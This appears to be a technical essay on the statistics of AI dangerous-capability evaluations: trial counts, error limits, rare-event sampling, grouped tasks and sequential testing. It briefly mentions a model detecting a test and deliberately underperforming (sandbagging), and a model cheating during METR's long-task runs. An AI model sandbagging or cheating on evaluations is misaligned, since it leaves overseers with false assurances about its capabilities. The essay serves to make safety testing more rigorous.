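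Evaluators don't need to correct for multiple tests if they presume that a model is dangerous in every capability and clear it only after rejecting all of those presumptions. With each test at the 5% level, a model that is dangerous in cybersecurity has at most a 5% chance of passing the cybersecurity test, and also requiring it to pass a biology test can't raise its chance of being cleared. This is called the intersection-union principle, and it holds even if the test results are correlated. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) used it to simplify the testing of generic drugs. The principle also lets evaluators run both one-sided tests in the TOST equivalence procedure at the 5% level.

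Requiring a model to pass several tests makes safe models harder to clear. A model with a 1% success rate passes one 30-trial test 74% of the time, but passes five independent tests 22% of the time. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives a similar example in which two tests with 80% power each have a joint power of 64%. To keep an 80% chance of clearing a safe model on five independent tests, evaluators would need about 96% power on each.

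One proposed remedy is to make each test easier to pass. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in their *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, point out that two independent tests at the 2.5% level would both wrongly succeed only 0.06% of the time. Running each at 15.8% would bring the joint error rate back up to 2.5% and give the tests more power. The FDA rejects such changes because it wants reliable evidence of each effect. A further objection for AI models is that the calculation assumes both null hypotheses are true, but a model may be dangerous in only one area. If it easily passed the other test, the relaxed rule would wrongly clear it nearly 16% of the time.

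Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who also presume danger, propose the Bonferroni correction and Simes's less strict alternative for evaluations of several capabilities at once. Evaluators need neither for a single decision to clear a model only if it passes every test. But a developer does need a correction if it publishes a list of ten capabilities that its model lacks and wants at most a 5% chance that the list contains any error. Without one, the list for a model at the threshold on all ten would have up to a 40% chance of containing at least one false entry.

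Evaluators also need a correction if they test one capability several times and accept any single pass. With three independent tests at the 5% level, a model at the threshold would pass at least one 14% of the time. A developer that tries several scaffolds and reports only the one with the fewest successes needs the same correction, even if it doesn't call them separate tests.

Niehaus and colleagues argue that the correction for multiple testing should depend on the decision being made. If the FDA limited the chance of even one error across all its studies, it would almost never approve a drug. Similarly, an AI company that decides separately on biology safeguards and cybersecurity safeguards can set a separate error limit for each, although its errors will still accumulate over many model versions.

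When a model is tested for several capabilities, the loss-ratio rule adds up their expected losses. If ten tests each leave a 0.5% chance of danger, and the dangers are independent, the model has a 4.9% chance of being dangerous in at least one way. At L = 100, the model as a whole would fail even though each capability would pass on its own.

### When the costs and odds are unknown

Nobody has good data on how often a model above a threshold leads to catastrophe. Kaur calls the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms "contested and largely unmeasured", and Vaccaro and colleagues point to substantial disagreement among experts about AI's risk to biosecurity. An evaluator might reasonably doubt that anyone can supply values for L or O.

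The rule is still useful without exact values of L and O because only their product affects the decision. Evaluators can use the data to calculate the highest value of L × O that would justify release. For the 30 failures, this is about 17. Someone who starts from even odds should support release only if a false clearance is at most about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts the prior probability of danger at 1% could support it up to a loss ratio of about 1,700. Readers can apply their own judgments, so the evaluators don't have to defend a single estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be.

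Large disagreements about the loss ratio L also lead to proportionally smaller disagreements about test size. In the example with success rates of 10% and 1%, starting from even odds, raising L a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,000, only about quadruples the number of straight failures needed, from 25 to 97. This assumes that the trials are independent and the elicitation works.

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) suggests testing at several significance levels instead of searching for the best one. The 30 failures reject a 10% success rate at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Reporting both results would show how much the conclusion depends on the significance level, but the company would still have to choose one level before deciding whether to release the model.

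### Does an extreme loss ratio forbid every release?

If L is infinite, Λ must be zero, and no test can achieve that as long as a dangerous model has some chance of failing every trial. Such a standard would forbid releasing even very weak models, since nobody can prove that their risk is exactly zero, though some people may think the possibility of a mass-casualty attack justifies it. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), a study of when automated systems should release their answers, notes that a system can avoid all false releases by never releasing anything. In one set of tests, its method made no false releases and still released answers in 77% of the cases where release was feasible. The method released individual answers rather than whole models, but the result shows that strict control of one error does not always make a system useless.

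A large but finite L makes unrestricted release hard to justify, but companies have options besides withholding the model. After the 30 failures, the model had a 5.4% chance of being dangerous. With L = 100, the expected cost is 5.4 units for releasing it and 0.95 for withholding it. Suppose the company could instead release it with safeguards that prevent 95% of the harm and cost users a tenth as much as withholding it. The expected cost would be about 0.37, so the company should choose this option. If L were 1,000, releasing the model with safeguards would have an expected cost of about 2.8, compared with 0.95 for withholding it, so withholding would be best.

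These figures depend on how well the safeguards work, which needs its own evidence. An extreme loss ratio is usually a reason to consider more options and run better tests, not to stop testing. In an example from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If three independent campaigns of this kind all failed, the evidence would meet the standard for L = 100 and even odds.

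### Fixed limits, minimax rules and expert judgment

A regulator that doesn't want to debate priors for every model can set a fixed limit on false clearances. The FDA, for example, commonly limits the chance of falsely finding that a drug has a benefit to 2.5%. A fixed limit is easy to audit and hard for a developer to adjust after seeing the results. But the same limit, say 5%, might apply whether the missed danger is a nuisance or a pandemic. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that approving a generic drug is a decision and not purely an inference, and found that weighing the consequences gave seriously different results from the usual significance tests.

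The loss-ratio rule can supply the fixed limit. If evaluators clear a model only when Λ is at most 0.01, every result that leads to clearance is at most 1% as probable for the specified dangerous model as for the safe one. They will therefore clear that dangerous model at most 1% of the time. A regulator could choose L and O once for each kind of harm, publish the resulting limit and apply it to every developer.

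A minimax rule needs a value for L but no prior, because it makes the worst expected cost as small as possible. The expected cost is Lα if the model is dangerous and β if it is safe, where α is the false clearance rate and β is the false alarm rate. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so false clearances must be L times rarer than false alarms. When L is 1, this is the equal-error test that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1960. With L = 100 and the same amount of data as a conventional 5% and 80% test, the rule allows about 0.5% false clearances and 53% false alarms. A prior of even odds gives a stricter false clearance rate of 0.1%, so leaving out the prior doesn't always lead to more caution.

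Evaluators can ask experts for the missing numbers. In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *The Oracle's Gambit* uses a panel of language models in place of human experts to estimate the capabilities of five successive frontier models from benchmark evidence. Such a panel is fast and cheap, but language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

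When experts disagree about the prior probability of danger, evaluators shouldn't simply average their answers. Suppose three experts put it at 1%, 10% and 50%, and L is 100. The model's 30 failures then justify release under the first two priors but not the third. The evaluators can ask what the third expert knows that the others don't, or run 19 more trials. If the model fails those too, release is justified under all three priors.

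## How many trials does it take to conclude that a capability is absent?

One success can show that a model can do a task, but failures can only put an upper limit on how often it succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as conclusive evidence that a capability is present, and therefore a lower bound on what the system can do. To confirm that the success is genuine, evaluators should check that the scorer was right, that the answer had not leaked into the training data and that the model can do it again.

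Even a genuine success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds once in 30 trials, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.17% and the 95% upper bound is about 15%. When the threshold is a rate, evaluators still have to count successes across trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current evaluations readily produce evidence of what models can do, but rarely give rigorous evidence of what they can't do at the rates that matter for policy.

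### From straight failures to an upper bound

The earlier examples with 30 and 59 trials follow a general formula. If evaluators clear a model only when it fails all n independent trials, a model exactly at the threshold p₀ passes with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. To hold false clearances to a limit α, they need (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives

**n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀)**

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p₀) is negative. When α is 5%, ln α is close to −3, and when p₀ is small, ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀. The formula then reduces to n ≈ 3/p₀, which statisticians call the rule of three. Equivalently, after n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. For 30 failures, this gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

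If the model succeeds at least once, evaluators can use the exact bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k successes in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer successes is exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, as in the zero-success case. In 59 trials, the upper bound is just under 5% after no successes, 7.8% after one and 10.3% after two.

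Statistical software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. After 30 straight failures, the upper limit of that interval is 11.6%, compared with 9.5% for a one-sided 95% limit, so evaluators should state which they used.

Evaluators should state what they counted as a trial. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The interval therefore describes the share of prompts that are risky, not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

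The table shows how many independent trials evaluators need for different thresholds and clearance rules. The trial counts in the three middle columns keep the false-clearance rate to at most 5%, and those in the last column keep it to at most 1%.

| Threshold | Clear at 0 successes | Clear at 0 or 1 | Clear at 0, 1 or 2 | Clear at 0 (1% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 |
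| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the error limit from 5% to 1% raises the number of trials needed by only about half, while lowering the threshold tenfold raises it about tenfold. A developer can therefore run enough trials to be very sure that a model is below a 5% threshold, but may be unable to run enough to be even modestly confident that it is below 0.01%.

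### The price of allowing no successes

At a 5% threshold, the tests in the three middle columns are almost equally likely to catch a dangerous model, but they differ in how often they fail a safe one. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass the 59-trial test 55% of the time, the 93-trial test 76% of the time and the 124-trial test 87% of the time. Roughly doubling the number of trials therefore cuts false alarms for this model from 45% to 13%.

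A model has an 80% chance of passing the zero-success test if its success rate is about one-thirteenth of the threshold. If the evaluators allow up to two successes, a rate of about one-quarter of the threshold gives it the same chance.

A few harmful outputs can even be evidence that a model is safe. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test of 520 prompts. The riskier model should produce about five harmful outputs and the safer one two or three, so exactly one harmful output is nearly seven times as probable from the safer model. At much lower rates, neither model is likely to produce any harmful output, and a single one is more probable from the riskier model.

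Evaluators have to decide before the first trial how many successes a model can have and still be cleared, because switching to a more lenient rule after a success makes false clearances more likely. Allowing any successes makes sense only when each trial is a stand-in for the real harm, such as one step of a simulated attack. If a model completes an entire realistic attack even once, it has shown that it is capable of one, which is important even if its average success rate is low.

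### Certifying one model and comparing two

Evaluators need far fewer trials to show that one model is below a limit than to detect a difference between two models. For a harm rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep false clearances below 5%. To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% between two models with 80% power at the 5% level, evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and about 4,670 in a two-sided test.

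Part of this gap arises because the two calculations set different standards. The 299-prompt test limits only false clearances, and it would clear a model with a harm rate of 0.5% just 22% of the time. To clear that model 80% of the time, evaluators would need about 1,940 prompts and would have to allow up to 12 harmful outputs. The comparison uses nearly 7,400 prompts across the two models, so on equal terms it needs about four times as many. It needs more because evaluators have to test two models instead of one, and because uncertainty in both estimates roughly doubles the variance of the difference.

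Showing that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one takes more trials than comparing the new model with a fixed rate. If the threshold is a fixed rate, the developer will usually learn more by testing the new model directly against it.

### How much can existing test suites establish?

Kaur also calculates whether eight published test suites are large enough to detect harm at two different rates. At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At 0.1%, it needs 2,995, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect result on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

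The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% on the smallest suite to 59% on the largest. If the rates are 8% and 4%, half of the suites have adequate power.

Kaur audits only the size of the suites. The audit applies the same assumed harm rates to every suite, based on published estimates that Kaur describes as sparse. The smallest suite, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether models refuse too often, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither directly measures how often a model gives harmful answers. The calculations also treat all prompts as independent, although suites often contain many variants of one template. The percentages are therefore best read as what a suite of a given size could achieve under good conditions.

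Even a large, well-designed test suite bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those it contains, and someone who wants to misuse a model will look for prompts that work better.

### Better elicitation can replace volume

Skilled red-teamers can make a dangerous model reveal itself far more often than a fixed list of prompts can. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. After n independent failures, the likelihood ratio is

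**Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ**

In Kaur's example of a red-team campaign, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. One failed campaign gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds of danger by nine. Suppose the evaluators instead used single prompts that drew harmful answers 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from a safe one. They would need about 4,400 consecutive failures to get the same evidence.

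The strength of the evidence from a failure depends on the campaign's success rates against both dangerous and safe models. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. If it succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would provide no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Red teams often report only their attack success rate, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

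An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one independent trial, not 100. A second requires starting again without any information from the first, ideally with a different expert.

To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Suppose they run 30 independent campaigns against the control and 27 succeed. Their best estimate of q₁ is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is only 76%. If q₀ is 10%, three failed campaigns against the new model give Λ = 0.0014 using the estimate and 0.019 using the lower bound. A developer that uses the lower bound and needs Λ to be at most 0.01, the loss-ratio standard for L = 100 and even odds, would need a fourth failed campaign.

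The control should be only slightly above the threshold, because a much more capable model might succeed despite a poor scaffold and make the test look more sensitive than it is. The control also can't rule out sandbagging. If the new model detects the test and deliberately underperforms while the control does not, the measured q₁ will be too high.

Evaluators also need q₀, which they can estimate with a model known to lack the capability. If they have no such model, they should assume a high value, because that makes the failures weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

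### Estimating success rates too low to observe

With 100,000 trials and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 0.003%. Few evaluators could run a long agent task that many times. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate very low success rates from far fewer runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests both.

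The milestone method divides a task into steps. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that step. They then multiply the results:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 done) × … × P(last step | all earlier steps done)

If an agent completes each of four steps 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs. A hundred full runs would almost certainly all fail, while 25 attempts at each step would probably include at least one success at every step.

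Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that language-model agents could sometimes solve, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each step. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent completed every step in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task. When they graded only the final answer, which is all an attacker cares about, it fell outside for seven. The method consistently underestimated success under this grading because agents reached correct answers by routes that the steps did not cover. They had deliberately chosen tasks whose steps depended on one another, so the bias may be larger on open-ended tasks.

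Phuong and colleagues used the expert best-of-N method for steps that an agent could not complete alone. At each point, the model proposes N actions, which the evaluators rank by the probability the model gives them. An expert picks the first one on the list that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the evaluators multiply the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

This factor is at most one half, even when the model's most likely action is correct and nearly every alternative would work too. A task with ten easy steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little relation to the true rates and were always too low. Both methods therefore err toward false clearances, and neither should be the basis for clearing a model.

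### What has followed the 2024 methods

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what the milestone method can prove when every attempt fails. It reanalyses one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps.

If an agent failed all 40 attempts at a whole task, the 97.5% upper bound on its success rate would be 8.8%. If the 40 failures were instead split equally, with ten at each of four steps, 8.8% would be the upper bound on a success rate shared by all four steps. The agent has to complete every step, so the bound for the whole task would then be 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

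That bound covers one complete run, but an attacker can try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts at single steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 results cover at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they cover only 10, because its four successes no longer have to be consecutive. Real agents can often save files, passwords and access, so the larger figure will often be too high.

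The difference grows with the attacker's budget. To conclude that the chance of success over a million attempts at a four-step task is at most 0.01%, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if the agent always restarts and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

These results assume that there is no other route to the goal and that an agent does no better in real use than from the evaluators' prepared starting points. They also assume that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the tests showed. Suppose a hidden factor, such as a lucky choice of plan, makes the agent succeed at every step or fail at every step. The bound for the whole task is then 8.8% again, so dividing the task into steps hasn't lowered it. The step-by-step tests can't detect this, so evaluators also need some complete runs.

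Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of the methods they named. While the model writes its answers, the procedure pauses several times to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies promising texts, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, unlike those from the 2024 methods.

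The savings depend on the grouping. For one prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The better groupings were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but grouping by a toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. Over 40 repeats with one of the best groupings, the estimates averaged 0.0013% with a spread of 0.0020%, so a single run can give a result far below the true rate even though the method is unbiased.

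Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials further. Evaluators sample from a version of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers, then weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show why a single answer per prompt is weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

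Importance sampling can fail if the altered model rarely takes some of the original model's routes to harm. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the few samples that take these routes can receive extremely large weights, which make the estimate unstable or cause it to collapse. If no sample takes them, the estimate omits that part of the risk.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) encountered the problem of missing routes when studying very small models' outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and returned an estimate of zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. That method scored best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, while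 the paper's own, less biased method usually scored best when the penalties were about equal. Evaluators who consider a missed danger far worse than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

These newer sampling methods have worked on short texts from fixed prompts, where a program can score thousands of outputs. The tests so far don't show that the methods would reduce the number of runs needed to evaluate a cyberattack or a laboratory project, which involves tools, long delays and many possible routes. The methods also produce estimates rather than upper bounds, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a higher success rate. If an agent fails 30 independent full runs, evaluators who can't defend stronger assumptions about the task should still report an upper bound of 9.5% on its success rate.

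## What if tasks are few, attempts are related or testing stops early?

After 30 failures in 30 runs, the upper bound of 9.5% is correct only if the runs are independent and the evaluators chose that number of runs in advance. Agent evaluations often break both conditions. Realistic tasks are slow to build and expensive to run. In some benchmarks, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, *HiBayES*, 2025). Evaluators therefore tend to write a few dozen tasks and have the model attempt each one several times, as OpenAI did with its 34 CVE-Bench tasks. They may also watch the results come in and stop once the answer looks clear.

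### Luck within a task and differences between tasks

A model's average score varies for two reasons. It may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a different set of tasks of the same kind would give a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper behind much of the current advice, separates the two. In slightly simplified notation, the variance of the average is

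**(B + W/K) / T**

Here T is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. B is the variance of the model's true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance of single attempts at the same task. Adding tasks reduces the whole expression, while adding attempts reduces only the W/K term.

In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 30 tasks, the formula gives these standard errors:

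| Attempts per task | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 60 | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 120 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 3,000 | 5.3 points |

Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error would stay at about 5.3 points. Ninety different tasks attempted once each would give the same precision.

Making the model less random doesn't avoid this. Miller considers true-or-false questions with the same spread of success rates. If the evaluator turns the randomness off, the model always gives its likelier answer, so if it used to get a question right 60% of the time, it now always gets it right. This removes the random variation in its answers to each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

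Whether differences between tasks count as error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. B adds no uncertainty to the first, because the evaluators tested every question they care about. A claim that a model is below a danger threshold usually concerns the second, since attackers won't limit themselves to the evaluators' 30 tasks.

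Two sets of tasks can have the same average score but a different balance between B and W. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. Performance varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, while models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on logic problems. Extra attempts would therefore help more with the logic problems.

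### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the information lost to grouping with the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of results in each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups. The grouping doesn't matter when ρ is 0, and every result in a group is the same when ρ is 1. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Miller's example, ρ is 1/3, so with ten attempts per task the design effect is 4, and 300 runs have an effective sample size of 75.

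The risk of wrongly clearing a model can be higher than this suggests. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate, evaluators need 59 straight failures to clear a model, and they run six tasks ten times each. A model that always completes 5% of such tasks and never completes the rest is exactly at the threshold. It would fail all 60 runs if it could do none of the six tasks, which has a 74% chance of happening (0.95⁶). If the runs were independent, the chance of 60 failures would be 4.6%. With ρ at 0.5 instead of 1, and success rates that follow a beta distribution (a common choice), the false clearance rate is still about 41%.

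A simple remedy is to treat each task as one trial and count it as a success if any attempt succeeds. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the 9.5% bound applies to the chance that it completes a new task within ten attempts. The bound holds no matter how closely the ten attempts are related, as long as the tasks are independent.

Tasks often aren't independent, because evaluators build several from one template or one piece of software. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.74 between problems from the same template,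 the design effect is 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

The formula is an approximation. For the ten templates, it predicted a standard deviation 2.8 times that of the ungrouped test, but Qiu measured 3.5 times on held-out problems. The ungrouped test used much of a small pool of templates, so its score varied less than the formula assumes. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact. Evaluators can estimate ρ before testing a new model. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten randomly chosen systems predicted the effect for a typical other system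 to within 3%, except when all the tasks came from one repository.

### Error bars for grouped results

When the groups are already in the data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

**SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)**

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group (each pair counts twice), and s̄ is the overall average. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent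 questions.

Clustered standard errors estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the test, so they need a fair number of groups. Qiu tested a closely related method that repeatedly resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 85% with ten, and never when all the tasks came from one repository. Clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, fall to zero when every run fails.

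Qiu got better results by widening ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from other data. For average success on a single attempt, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, they contained it 76% of the time with ten templates. That is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, which often need to estimate a patient attacker's chance of success over many attempts.

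### Intervals for small tests

Ordinary error bars can be wrong even when the questions are independent. Most rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. In small tests with grouped questions, neither ordinary nor clustered intervals were reliable. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

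For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They consider exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, the kind used for the 9.5% bound, to be wider than necessary.

Their advice suits general benchmarks better than clearance decisions. Their main simulations average over success rates from 0% to 100%, but clearance depends on rates near zero, where the Wilson interval can be too narrow. With a 5% threshold, a one-sided 95% Wilson bound would clear a model after 52 straight failures, and a model exactly at the threshold would pass 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian bound requires 58 failures, which still lets such a model pass slightly more than 5% of the time. The exact bound requires 59 and keeps that rate below 5%, which seems worth running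 seven more trials than the Wilson bound requires.

### Sharing information between tasks

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software uses hierarchical Bayesian models. These estimate a success rate for each group of tasks but assume that the rates come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread are estimated from the data. This method, called partial pooling, pulls the estimate for a group with few results towards the average but barely changes the estimate for a group with many. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points and for scores near a threshold. They point out that if the threshold is 25%, few people would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, so evaluators should report how uncertain the score is.

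For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate falls halfway between the two scores and has a much wider interval, which better reflects how little we can learn about general ability from two subjects.

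When NIST applied similar statistical models to results from 22 language models, it often got narrower intervals for the wider population of questions than simple averages gave, but it had to make more assumptions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a dangerous-capability evaluation, also used partial pooling to combine results from five laboratory tasks.

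Partial pooling can understate a dangerous capability that appears in only a few tasks. If a model fails 29 tasks and reliably completes one, that one task may be worrying, but pooling pulls the estimate for it towards the other 29. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each task as well. Partial pooling can also produce intervals that are too narrow. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), also from the UK institute, reports simulations in which hierarchical intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

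Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's, a rule that seems wrong for safety decisions. Small samples produce wide intervals, so the less data evaluators collect on one model, the more easily it passes as equivalent to another. An equivalence test with a fixed margin doesn't have this flaw.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

None of these methods can make up for a lack of tasks. METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and in May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

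Evaluators can learn very little from five tasks, however often a model attempts them. If a model can complete four of the five, the 95% lower bound on its success rate for tasks of that length is 34%, so the evaluators can't conclude that it completes at least half of such tasks. If it can complete only one, they can't conclude that it completes fewer than half. At the 5% level, they could draw the first conclusion only if the model completed all five tasks, and the second only if it completed none.

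With so few long tasks, small scoring decisions can change the result greatly. In June 2026, METR reported the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. A developer with a threshold in that range could have defended placing the model above or below it, and more attempts at the same tasks would not have settled the question.

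### Why repeated looks inflate errors

A 5% error limit applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance. Evaluators with a limited budget want to stop as soon as they have an answer, but each extra look at the data gives them another chance to be wrong.

Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and a model's true success rate is exactly 10%. The evaluators run an exact test after every trial and clear the model as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. The table shows when they could clear it and how the chance of a false clearance grows.

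| Trial | Successes at which they would clear the model | Chance of a false clearance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 10.3% |

Each test is valid by itself, but the evaluators have given the model four chances to pass. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

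Some early stopping is harmless. If the plan is to clear a model only after 59 failures in 59 trials, evaluators can stop at the first success, because the model can no longer be cleared. For a model with a 20% success rate, testing would end after five trials on average. Stopping early to clear a model is dangerous, and so is adding trials after a disappointing result.

### Two stopping limits

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every trial. It works as follows:

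1. The evaluators choose a success rate that counts as dangerous and one that counts as safe, say 10% and 1%. They also choose their error limits, say 5% for false clearances (α) and 20% for false alarms (β).
2. After each trial, they update the likelihood ratio Λ, which starts at 1 and falls as evidence of safety builds up. Each failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10.
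3. They clear the model if Λ falls to α/(1 − β), which is 0.0625 here.
4. They raise the alarm if Λ rises to (1 − α)/β, which is 4.75 here.
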